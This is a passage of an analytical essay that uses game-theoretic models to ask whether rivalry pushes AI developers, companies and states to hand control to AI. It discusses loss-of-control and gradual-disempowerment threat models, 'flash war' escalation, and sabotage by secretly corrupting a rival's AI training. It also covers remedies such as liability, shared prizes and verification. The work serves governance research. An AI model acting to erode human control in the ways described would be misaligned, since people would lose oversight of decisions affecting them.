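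Even a developer with no competitors would face the same table. Pistillo and colleagues bring in competition by arguing that a developer loses the most by delaying when an early lead could become permanent. They quote an Anthropic document on global AI leadership, which suggests that once AI models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If so, little would be left for the follower, which destroys most of the value of waiting in the preemption models. The expectation of a lasting lead is enough to start a race, even if it turns out to be wrong.

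### Rivalry or a better tool?

The productivity gains alone could explain much of the delegation so far. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In one safety project, AI agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, a developer would want help like this even if it had no competitors.

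The same explanation accounts for the decisions that people have kept. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model made the better suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If these rates held generally, AI would choose better than researchers more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. Another copy of Claude judged both tests, knowing how each session had ended, so the numbers are rough. Still, Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to leave people in charge of research direction for now.

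This also makes it hard to count the remaining human decisions as evidence of restraint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. A developer gives up nothing by keeping people in charge of work they do better than AI. Keeping them in charge once AI did the work better would show restraint, but no developer has yet faced that choice across all its research.

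There is also some direct evidence that rivalry matters. Anthropic says it would expect its figures on delegation and oversight to shift if developers coordinated their pace, though it doesn't say in which direction or by how much. Rivalry also limits what outsiders can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The details might have helped those developers catch up, but their removal also leaves competitors knowing less about how close Anthropic is to a handover. In the models of rivals who can't observe each other, such uncertainty can preserve some willingness to wait, or make a nervous competitor move sooner.

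### Promises that depend on rivals

Since Hassabis and Amodei discussed a joint pause at the World Economic Forum, Anthropic has stated in writing that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that a pause by one company would change which developer was in front but would not create the wider public deliberation it thinks is missing.

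This is how a developer would behave in the earlier two-player example, where waiting was worthwhile only if the rival was likely enough to wait too. But a developer that didn't want to wait could make the same promise, since it requires nothing of the developer until the others agree. Anthropic's actions in the meantime fit either interpretation. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. While METR was still collecting its evidence, Amodei published a call for the industry to slow down.

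Some safety policies also let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious risk, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

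This argument is close to Tan's cancellation effect, and it also fails if a second dangerous system would add much to the risk. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, and the promise to remain more protective should prevent two companies with the same policy from lowering each other's standards step by step. But one careless developer could still pull everyone else's standards down to just above its own. In any case, both exceptions concern safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and neither would require a company to give AI more authority over its decisions.

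Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, some of whose colleagues at METR worked on the assessment, believes it already has. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as AI does more of the research, but hasn't yet said which decisions. If they were few and quick to make, the requirement should slow Anthropic only slightly, so competition would be a poor excuse for not adopting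 it.

### Lost business instead of a lost prize

Most companies use AI but don't develop it. An insurer or a haulage firm that sees a competitor succeed with AI can often buy a similar system, perhaps from the same supplier. It is therefore unlikely to lose the opportunity permanently by moving second, but it may lose business while it waits.

Take a company with yearly sales of 100 and costs of 95. Handing control to AI would cut its costs by 10. Once all its rivals have done so, competition lowers prices by 8%. If the company sells the same quantity throughout, its yearly profits are as follows:

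| | Keeps people in charge | Hands over control | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has handed over control | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| All rivals have | −3 | 7 | 10 |

The gain is 10 in both cases. An owner who thinks human control is worth 6 a year will give it up even without rivals, because AI is cheaper. An owner who values it at 12 will keep people in charge and accept a profit of 5, until rivals' lower prices turn that profit into a loss. This owner would still prefer human control but can't cover the losses for long. In this example, rivalry changes the decision only for owners who value human control at more than it costs them.

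If companies hand control to AI to save money, a monopoly should do it as readily as a company with many competitors and the same possible savings. If they do it because of their rivals, they should do it sooner when those rivals already have. We can't tell which explanation is right just by counting how many companies use AI.

### How each adopter hurries the next

The example so far leaves out timing and assumes that customers stay. In practice, some will leave for cheaper competitors and not return, so a company that hands over control later will apply AI to a smaller business. In the option model, this raises the cost of waiting. With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, as before, the trigger falls quickly as this cost rises. The link between the first two columns below is an assumption, but the rest follows from the earlier formulas. The last column again gives the option's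 value when the project is worth its cost of 100.

| Rivals that have handed over control | Cost of waiting | Trigger, as a multiple of cost | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2.00 | 25.0 |
| Half | 8% | 1.39 | 12.1 |
| All | 12% | 1.23 | 7.6 |

Suppose handing over control would bring a company benefits of 1.5 times the cost. If no rivals have done so, the company should wait. It should hand over control once the cost of waiting reaches 6.7%, which in this example happens when a third of its rivals have moved. So if a third of an industry is unusually impatient, the other two thirds may follow even though nobody has learned anything new about whether the AI is safe. A company that foresaw this would move somewhat earlier, because it would expect its option to lose value.

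Even when every rival has handed control to AI, the company should wait until the benefits of doing so exceed the cost by 23%. Waiting also lets it see what happens to its rivals. In the worked example, learning whether the AI system could be trusted was worth giving up about a third of the prize. Waiting may therefore be worthwhile even if the company loses a few customers each year while it studies its competitors' mistakes.

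Falling prices can also reduce the benefit of following rivals. If competitors pass most of their savings on to customers and the company's sales shrink, there is less business left for AI to make cheaper. But the rivals' progress also raises the cost of not following them. The two effects cancelled out in Leahy's industry, but they need not for a company that already has customers and staff, because it can lose them if it doesn't follow.

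### One small step at a time

Companies are more likely to hand over control piece by piece than in the single decision that the options above assume. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. AI starts by handling emails and administration, then supervises departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money, and nobody intends to give up authority. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off the income that everyone depends on.

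Kulveit and co-authors (2025) extend this argument to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and support. If AI can supply both, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, and competition will penalise those that still do. People could lose control in this way without any AI system seizing power.

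Both works describe a mechanism without measuring how strong it is. The company in the earlier example might have ten departments, each of which would save 1 a year by handing control to AI. Once all its rivals have automated everything, the company would earn 7 by doing the same, and 1 less for each department it leaves to people. It could keep people in charge of six departments and still make a profit of 1. Competition prevents it from keeping people in charge everywhere, but leaves it considerable freedom to choose where to keep them. A careful company would automate the departments where mistakes are easy to correct and give up profit to keep people in charge of the others.

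A company has that freedom only if it has some profit to give up. In an industry that new companies can easily join, prices may fall until even a fully automated company only breaks even. A company that keeps people in charge of even one department will then lose money. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that companies will have "little choice" is therefore most convincing for industries with thin margins and many competitors. It is less convincing for a company with loyal customers or a strong brand, although its shareholders may still ask why it earns 1 when its rivals earn 7.

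Delegating to AI one department at a time also makes it harder to notice when the company can no longer easily go back. A company with ten departments that automates one can reverse the decision by borrowing staff from the other nine. After it has automated nine, it may have nobody left to borrow. Each step makes the earlier ones harder to reverse, but a manager who compares only the savings and risks of automating the next department will overlook this. A company with no rivals could make the same mistake, but competition makes it more likely by leaving less time to consider the steps together.

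### How far ordinary companies have gone

Ordinary companies automate a lot of work where they use AI, but the data show little sign of a general rush. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, often including "full task delegation". On Claude's website, people worked together with the AI in 52% of work uses, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

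Some gap between the two figures is to be expected, because companies use the programming interface to build AI into their own software, which suits tasks that run without supervision, while people visit the website to have a conversation. Neither figure measures how much of a company's work AI does. A firm that used Claude only to sort its incoming post would count as fully automated in the first set of data, even though people still made all its decisions and could go back to sorting the post by hand within a day.

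Adoption was also very uneven. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which software engineering dominated the use of AI agents and other sectors each accounted for very little. Even programmers gave the agents limited freedom. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch without human intervention. Only the longest stretches grew quickly. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since these studies.

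Slow adoption counts equally against the idea that competition was already forcing companies everywhere to give up control and the idea that AI was so much cheaper that any sensible company would have used it for everything. Many companies may have been waiting for better systems, as option theory recommends. Others had probably not found out what AI could do, or would have had to rebuild their software and retrain their staff first. Outside observers can't tell which companies chose to wait and which were just slow to change.

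An industry could seem unaffected by competition for years and then change within months. In the example above, a company whose benefits are 1.5 times the cost has no reason to react when a tenth of its rivals hand over control, but reacts once a third have. Software companies are likely to change first, because they use agents the most and their customers can often switch suppliers quickly. If competition is driving them, software companies whose direct competitors have cut human review should be cutting it sooner than equally capable ones whose competitors have not.

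## Do states face the same race?

Rivalry between states could destroy more of the value of waiting than rivalry between companies does. A company that keeps people in charge for too long may lose its customers, but a state may fear losing a war. States also have no government above them to enforce a promise to wait. As with companies, though, high stakes lead states to act early to beat a rival only if the first mover's advantage lasts and coming second is much worse.

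### How long would a lead last?

The case for a decisive advantage depends on AI that speeds up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The leading state might then learn to find its rivals' hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stopped them from retaliating. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and think the first mover's advantage might last for years or even indefinitely.

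To gain such a lead, a state would probably have to hand control of the research to AI, because thorough human review would slow it to human speed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that ran this process at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it. They fear that officials who see defeat as worse than disaster might accept a risk of 10% or more. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

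A tenfold speed-up doesn't by itself make a lead permanent. If a rival starts the same process a year later and progresses equally fast, it will reach each level of technology a year after the leader. During that year, the leader's systems could be ahead by as much as a decade of progress at today's pace, which might be enough to win a war. But the lead lasts only if the leader uses it to stop the rival from catching up.

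The United States had such an opportunity after 1945. It was the only state with atomic bombs until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. This history is only mildly reassuring, because a state that could disable a rival's AI without killing anyone might be less reluctant to do so.

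Nuclear weapons also limit what a leader could do to a rival that has them. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even far superior AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. The attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon on the first attempt, using a plan it could never test in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect their controls from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower keeps at least its independence, though it may lose influence and wealth. States without nuclear weapons have less protection.

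Inventing a technology first may not matter much. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany used more effectively in the Second. The gains depended on reorganising an army around the new weapon. This weakens the case for racing to build the best AI but could strengthen the case for racing to hand control to AI. If two states can buy or copy similar systems, the one that gives its systems more authority may gain the advantage.

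The worked example shows how much the length of the lead matters. As before, the system is trustworthy with probability 0.6, the prize is worth 100, and a failure costs each state 100. But now the prize is a stream of yearly benefits, and each year's counts for nine tenths of the previous year's. The first state to hand over control receives all of them until the other catches up, and half from then on. If that takes T years, the follower's share of the prize is

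s = ½ × 0.9ᵀ.

Waiting one period to learn whether the system is trustworthy stops paying when the rival's chance of moving during the wait reaches

(34 + 6s) / (94 − 114s).

| Years until the follower catches up | Follower's share | Worth of moving first | Worth of following | Waiting stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | −7 | −13 | 86% |
| 5 | 30% | 2 | −22 | 59% |
| 10 | 17% | 10 | −30 | 47% |
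| 20 | 6% | 16 | −36 | 39% |
| Never | 0% | 20 | −40 | 36% |

With a permanent lead, the threshold is 36%, the same as in the earlier example with a shared failure. If the lead lasts a year, the threshold is 86%, and going first is a losing bet that only fear of the rival could justify. Some incentive to preempt remains throughout the table because the leader's failure also harms the follower. If the follower were safe from that failure, following would be better unless the lead lasted more than about ten years.

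How long governments believe the lead would last matters more than how long it would really last. A state that thinks its rival is 50% likely to move should wait if it expects a five-year lead, but move if it expects a twenty-year one. Karl Mueller similarly argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, fear that a rival was close to achieving one could provoke an attack. Public talk of a permanent advantage could therefore cause a race even if no such advantage exists.

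### When machines leave people no time

Armies also compete to decide faster. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying danger as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he fears the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear. Because shooting first gives an advantage, even a small suspicion can become a reason to fire.

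Faster machines could make this problem worse. Suppose a state's officers need ten minutes to confirm a warning, but an attack directed by AI could destroy their missiles in five. The state may then let its own AI respond without them. Its rival then has to fear an error by that AI as well as a deliberate attack, and has a reason to respond faster too. Both states could end up leaving people out of these decisions, even though each would have preferred slower decisions on both sides.

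Human confirmation is a very short wait for information, so the earlier reasoning applies to it. Write w for the probability that a warning is real, L for what the state loses by responding late to a real attack, and W for the cost of responding to a false one. Assume that officers would recognise a false alarm if they had time. Letting the machine respond at once is better only if

w × L > (1 − w) × W.

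If a mistaken response is ten times as harmful as a late one, the warning must be more than 91% likely to be real to justify a response. If the state's weapons can survive a first strike, so that a late response is only a tenth as harmful as before, the threshold rises to 99%. But if a mistaken response is only a tenth as harmful as a late one, 9% is enough.

Competition over speed should therefore remove people first from defences against incoming missiles, where waiting can mean losing a ship and a mistake usually wastes only ammunition. Many warships already have guns that can fire automatically at such missiles. Some mistakes do far more harm, though. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

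### What nuclear powers delegated

Competition over speed does not always remove people from decisions. In the Cold War, both superpowers feared an attack that could kill their leaders within minutes, and both delegated some control over nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president, and Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of this arrangement. But the United States could still take back some of the control it had given its forces. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that officers there could not use them on their own.

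The Soviet Union went further towards automation. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, looked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the country's leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. In the deployed system, a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision to launch.

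Rivalry thus led states to move the decision to different people without handing it to machines. Delegating retaliation may even have preserved some of the value of waiting, because leaders who know their forces will retaliate without them have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Missile submarines, which are hard to find and destroy, have the same effect. Waiting was useful because some warnings were false. In 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

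This history supports only limited optimism. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so people had some time to think, and neither side had a machine that could judge warnings better than its officers. A modern commander may have only seconds, and may also have an AI that is better than people at recognising false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human approval could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They suggest requiring explicit approval for severe or escalatory attacks and worrying less about each minor engagement. This is consistent with the calculation above, but many minor engagements at machine speed could grow into a major one, which they call a "flash war" after the stock market's 2010 "flash crash".

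### "Speed wins"

The United States has since made speed an explicit goal of its military AI policy. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". Hegseth doesn't define alignment, which usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Courtney calls the strategy "an unambiguous mandate for wartime speeds of AI adoption".

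The sentence is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth doesn't order anyone to remove people from decisions to use force, but the strategy doesn't require human control either. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Hegseth also lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid deployment, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

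Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk. More importantly, the comparison leaves out whether the department could reverse a mistake. The strategy relies on "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", which is sensible for software that officers can stop using the next day but doesn't help with a failure that starts a war. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how a model behaves before people start to depend on it. He also requires systems with replaceable parts, which should make it easier to exchange one AI model for another. But returning the work to people would be harder if the department had rebuilt its routines around AI, as Hegseth says it must.

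### Deterrence by sabotage

Even if neither state can trust the other to wait, each might threaten to make moving first useless. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might start by secretly corrupting the AI's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and bomb them only as a last resort. Expecting this, neither state would make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, because data centres are hard to hide and defend. Building them underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

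The earlier two-player example shows how such a threat could preserve waiting. There, each state expected 27 if both waited, 20 if it moved alone, −40 if only its rival moved, and −10 if both did. Now let a state that is left waiting stop its rival's move with probability m, and suppose that success puts both back to waiting together. Being left waiting is then worth

27m − 40(1 − m).

This exceeds −10 when m is above 45%. Waiting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other. Even with a 40% chance of successful sabotage, a state would need to be 43% sure that its rival would wait, instead of 81%.

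The result depends on the saboteur losing little by trying. If the rival would respond to an attempt with attacks that caused the saboteur a loss of 30, sabotage would have to succeed 90% of the time to have the same effect. If the loss were more than 37, even sabotage that always succeeded would not be enough. Mueller discusses how a state could deter attacks on its AI projects by threatening retaliation, protecting its facilities or offering reassurance. The first two would weaken the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. Secret sabotage is harder to punish because the victim may not know who did it, but if the victim doesn't know it was attacked at all, it won't learn to fear further attacks.

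Governments would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart without access to a state's secrets. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The threat of sabotage could then bring back the reciprocal fear it was supposed to remove.

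The American strategy also casts some doubt on the claim that states already accept this standoff. If the department expected rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, it would have little reason to announce "Military AI Dominance" as its goal. Perhaps it thinks its projects are too modest to provoke an attack, or doesn't believe rivals would carry out the threat.

Even in a stable standoff, states might waste some of the time they gained. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed makes developers neglect safety. Sabotage could also distort the information that makes waiting worthwhile. If hackers secretly tampered with an AI's training and it then behaved badly, its developers might draw the wrong conclusions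 about AI in general, or fail to notice that this particular system was unsafe.

The threat also applies mainly to building powerful AI. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether officers still make the decisions in a command post. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states bring AI into military command, with people approving the most serious actions. Two states could deter each other from building a superintelligence and still gradually give control of their armed forces to the AI systems they already have.

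### What the United States and China have said

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's written account and China's official summary both include this point. Neither government explained how it would apply the principle to the warning and planning systems that decision depends on, and the statement did not cover other weapons.

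CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that neither government explicitly mentioned competition over technology in its account of the May 2026 talks between President Trump and Xi in Beijing. When Xi visited Washington in September, both leaders spoke publicly about AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI development to be "always under human control", while Trump had posted earlier that AI should stay "exactly where it is".

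The written results were more modest than Xi's speech. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence". None of these commitments requires either state to keep any decision under human control. The incident channel could still help if one side's AI made a mistake that looked like an attack, provided people had enough time to use it.

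Human control came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Xi expresses the view that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

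The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the claim of a joint agreement in a television interview the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a ship's automatic guns. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved, which might allow AI to run a battle once someone had approved the start. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

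| Date | Position | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | AI development stays under human control | Xi's public remarks |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
| November 2026 | AI always remains under human control | China's written account, as Xi's view |
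| November 2026 | People take part in military decisions, or in major ones | Bessent's interview |

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. That is plausible for nuclear weapons and the largest operations, where a mistake could do so much damage that each state has good reason to keep people involved whatever its rival does. But because each state has that reason anyway, its promise is weak evidence of whether it would give up an advantage to wait. A state would give up much more by promising to keep people in charge of air defence or cyberattacks, where a few seconds can decide the outcome, and neither government has done so in writing.

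## What would make waiting worthwhile again?

Competition makes waiting unattractive when an actor could lose the prize to a faster rival, can't tell what that rival will do, and would bear only part of the damage its own haste might cause. A remedy can address any of these three conditions. The two-player example allows a rough comparison of remedies. In that example, an actor had to be 81% confident that its rival would wait before waiting became the better choice.

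### Liability for a failed handover

Suppose that an actor must pay a charge of c if it hands over control and the system fails. Failure has a probability of 0.4, so moving costs 0.4c more on average, and the confidence an actor needs in its rival falls to

(30 − 0.4c) / 37.

A charge of 20 on an actor that moves lowers how likely the rival must be to wait, for waiting to be worthwhile, from 81% to 59%. A charge of 75 lowers it to zero, and with any larger charge, waiting is better even if the rival is certain to move. A larger shared catastrophe can't do this, because it also harms an actor that stays out of the race.

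The charge can be halved, to 37.5, if the money goes to a rival that kept people in control, because it then rewards waiting as well as penalizing haste.

Tan calculates that in a winner-takes-all race, the charge should be twice what the catastrophe costs each state. In the earlier example of Tan's model, each state loses 10 in a catastrophe, and without liability the race begins once the prize is worth 1.67. A charge of 20 raises this level to

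(1 + 0.4 × 20) / 0.6 = 15,

which is where a planner who cared about both states would deploy. A charge of 10 raises it to 8.33. Tan concludes that the full charge eliminates the "suicide region" of deployments at an expected loss. In fact, the charge only moves that region. It also makes leading less profitable, so the leader now breaks even at 21.67, and between 15 and 21.67 it would still deploy at a loss. This matters less than before, because in that range the two states together gain.

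A bankrupt company couldn't pay the charge, and no court could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Tan therefore wants the actor to post the money beforehand, in an account with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, which keeps the capital in a separate legal entity. The actor would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because that loss is certain, the sum can be smaller than Tan's formula implies. A certain loss of 8 deters as much as a 40% chance of losing 20, and in the two-player example a deposit of 30 replaces the charge of 75. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a leader expecting complete dominance might willingly forfeit the money.

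Liability can also be too high. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company without competitors should pay for all the harm it causes only if it also receives all the benefit. If its customers gain twice as much as it earns, it should pay for a third of the harm. A higher charge would stop it from deploying systems that are worth the risk to society.

With two companies, even the right charge may not be enough, because each can still gain by deploying first. Suppose an AI system has a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, both companies' systems are safe or unsafe together, and one period of testing would reveal which. A safe system earns the industry 1 per period. Leaving aside any advantage over the rival, deploying before the test loses money on average once a company's liability exceeds 1.5. But Choi and colleagues' formulas imply that the companies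 may still race until liability reaches 2.7 if the first to deploy keeps 90% of the later market, or 1.8 if it keeps 60%. Choi and colleagues conclude that governments should also reduce the first mover's advantage, and may need to regulate deployment directly where they can't. In their model, a company can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, but after an irreversible handover of control it couldn't, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

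American companies already face ordinary liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues for keeping this liability alongside new regulation, because neither is enough alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But a rule based on fault is a weaker deterrent. If courts found a company at fault in only half of all failures, the necessary charge would double from 75 to 150. Liability would achieve even less between states, since no court could collect from a government that had just gained a decisive military advantage.

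### A larger share for the follower

An actor also has less reason to hurry if it can expect part of the prize when it comes second. Tan derives the share that the follower needs as

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

where π is the chance of safety (0.6 in the earlier example), D is each state's loss in a catastrophe (10) and I is the cost of deployment (1). With these numbers, the share is 4/9, or about 0.44.

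| Follower's share of the prize | Prize at which the race begins | Prize at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 11.1 |
| 40% | 8.33 | 13.9 |
| 44% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | never | 16.7 |

With a 44% share, the race begins exactly where the leader breaks even, which is also the planner's threshold, so sharing the prize eliminates the suicide region. A small share achieves little, since a quarter of the prize raises the starting level only to 3.33. But if the shares were equal, neither state would want to bear the burden of going first, however safe the technology became, and they could end up in a war of attrition like the one Dai and colleagues describe. Tan would rather share too much than too little, because the losses from delay are finite. That is sensible if the catastrophe would be permanent, although those losses could include many lives.

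In the two-player example, guaranteeing a quarter of the prize to an actor left waiting lowers the necessary confidence from 81% to 41%. Guaranteeing half the prize lowers it to zero, and so does guaranteeing a quarter and adding a charge of 37.5 on failure. A combination may be easier to achieve than either measure at full strength.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and others put forward in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. The clause was meant to spread the benefits widely, but spreading them widely makes it less effective at slowing a race. In Tan's example, the leader has to give up 44% of the prize if the follower gets all of that share, and 89% if the follower gets none of it.

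A more serious problem is that the winner would have to pay just when it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Huisman and colleagues raised the same objection to payments between ordinary firms. Companies could partly solve this by exchanging shares beforehand, so that each already owned part of its rival, though competition law might prevent it. States have no obvious equivalent, because they can't divide military dominance the way companies can divide profits, and a state that had achieved it could ignore any treaty. The bills now before Congress, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), contain no plan for sharing the prize among rivals.

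### Verification

An actor needs less trust if it can see what its rival is doing. Suppose that inspectors have a probability m of discovering a rival's plan to hand over control, early enough for the other actor to move at the same time. A rival they caught would get −10 instead of 20, and the actor that had waited would get −10 instead of −40. The necessary confidence falls to

30(1 − m) / 37,

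which is 41% if inspectors catch half of all attempts.

Tan expects verification to work best while neither side is close to deployment. A leader that is sure its rival is years behind can take its time. But with reliable information, the laggard also learns when it is about to lose, and Tan worries that this would cause a last-minute sprint. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the leader is about to deploy a system with a 60% chance of being safe. Letting the leader go first is worth −4 to the laggard, so the laggard would rather deploy its own system first if that system has more than a 35% chance of being safe. The probability of a catastrophe could then rise from 40% to almost 65%.

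Tan proposes combining verification with a shared prize. If the follower can count on a quarter of the prize, it will sprint only with a system that has at least a 49% chance of being safe. If it can count on 44% of the prize, the required chance rises to 62%, which is higher than the leader's, so a follower with a less safe system will hold back.

Computer chips are perhaps the easiest thing for inspectors to count, but even their sellers may lose track of them. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about an alleged diversion of its chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang claimed he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Better tracking of chips and data centres would make it harder to train a powerful system in secret, but inspectors would learn little from it about human control over AI.

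Inspectors inside a company can see much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators roughly the same access its employees have. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work in a similar way. AI evaluators with this access could also see whether people still made the important decisions and had enough time to think about them.

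Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. A White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups objected in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for mandatory independent audits. Rival states are unlikely to give each other's inspectors this kind of access to their armed forces, so verification will probably be much better between companies than between governments.

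### Compulsory delays and minimum standards

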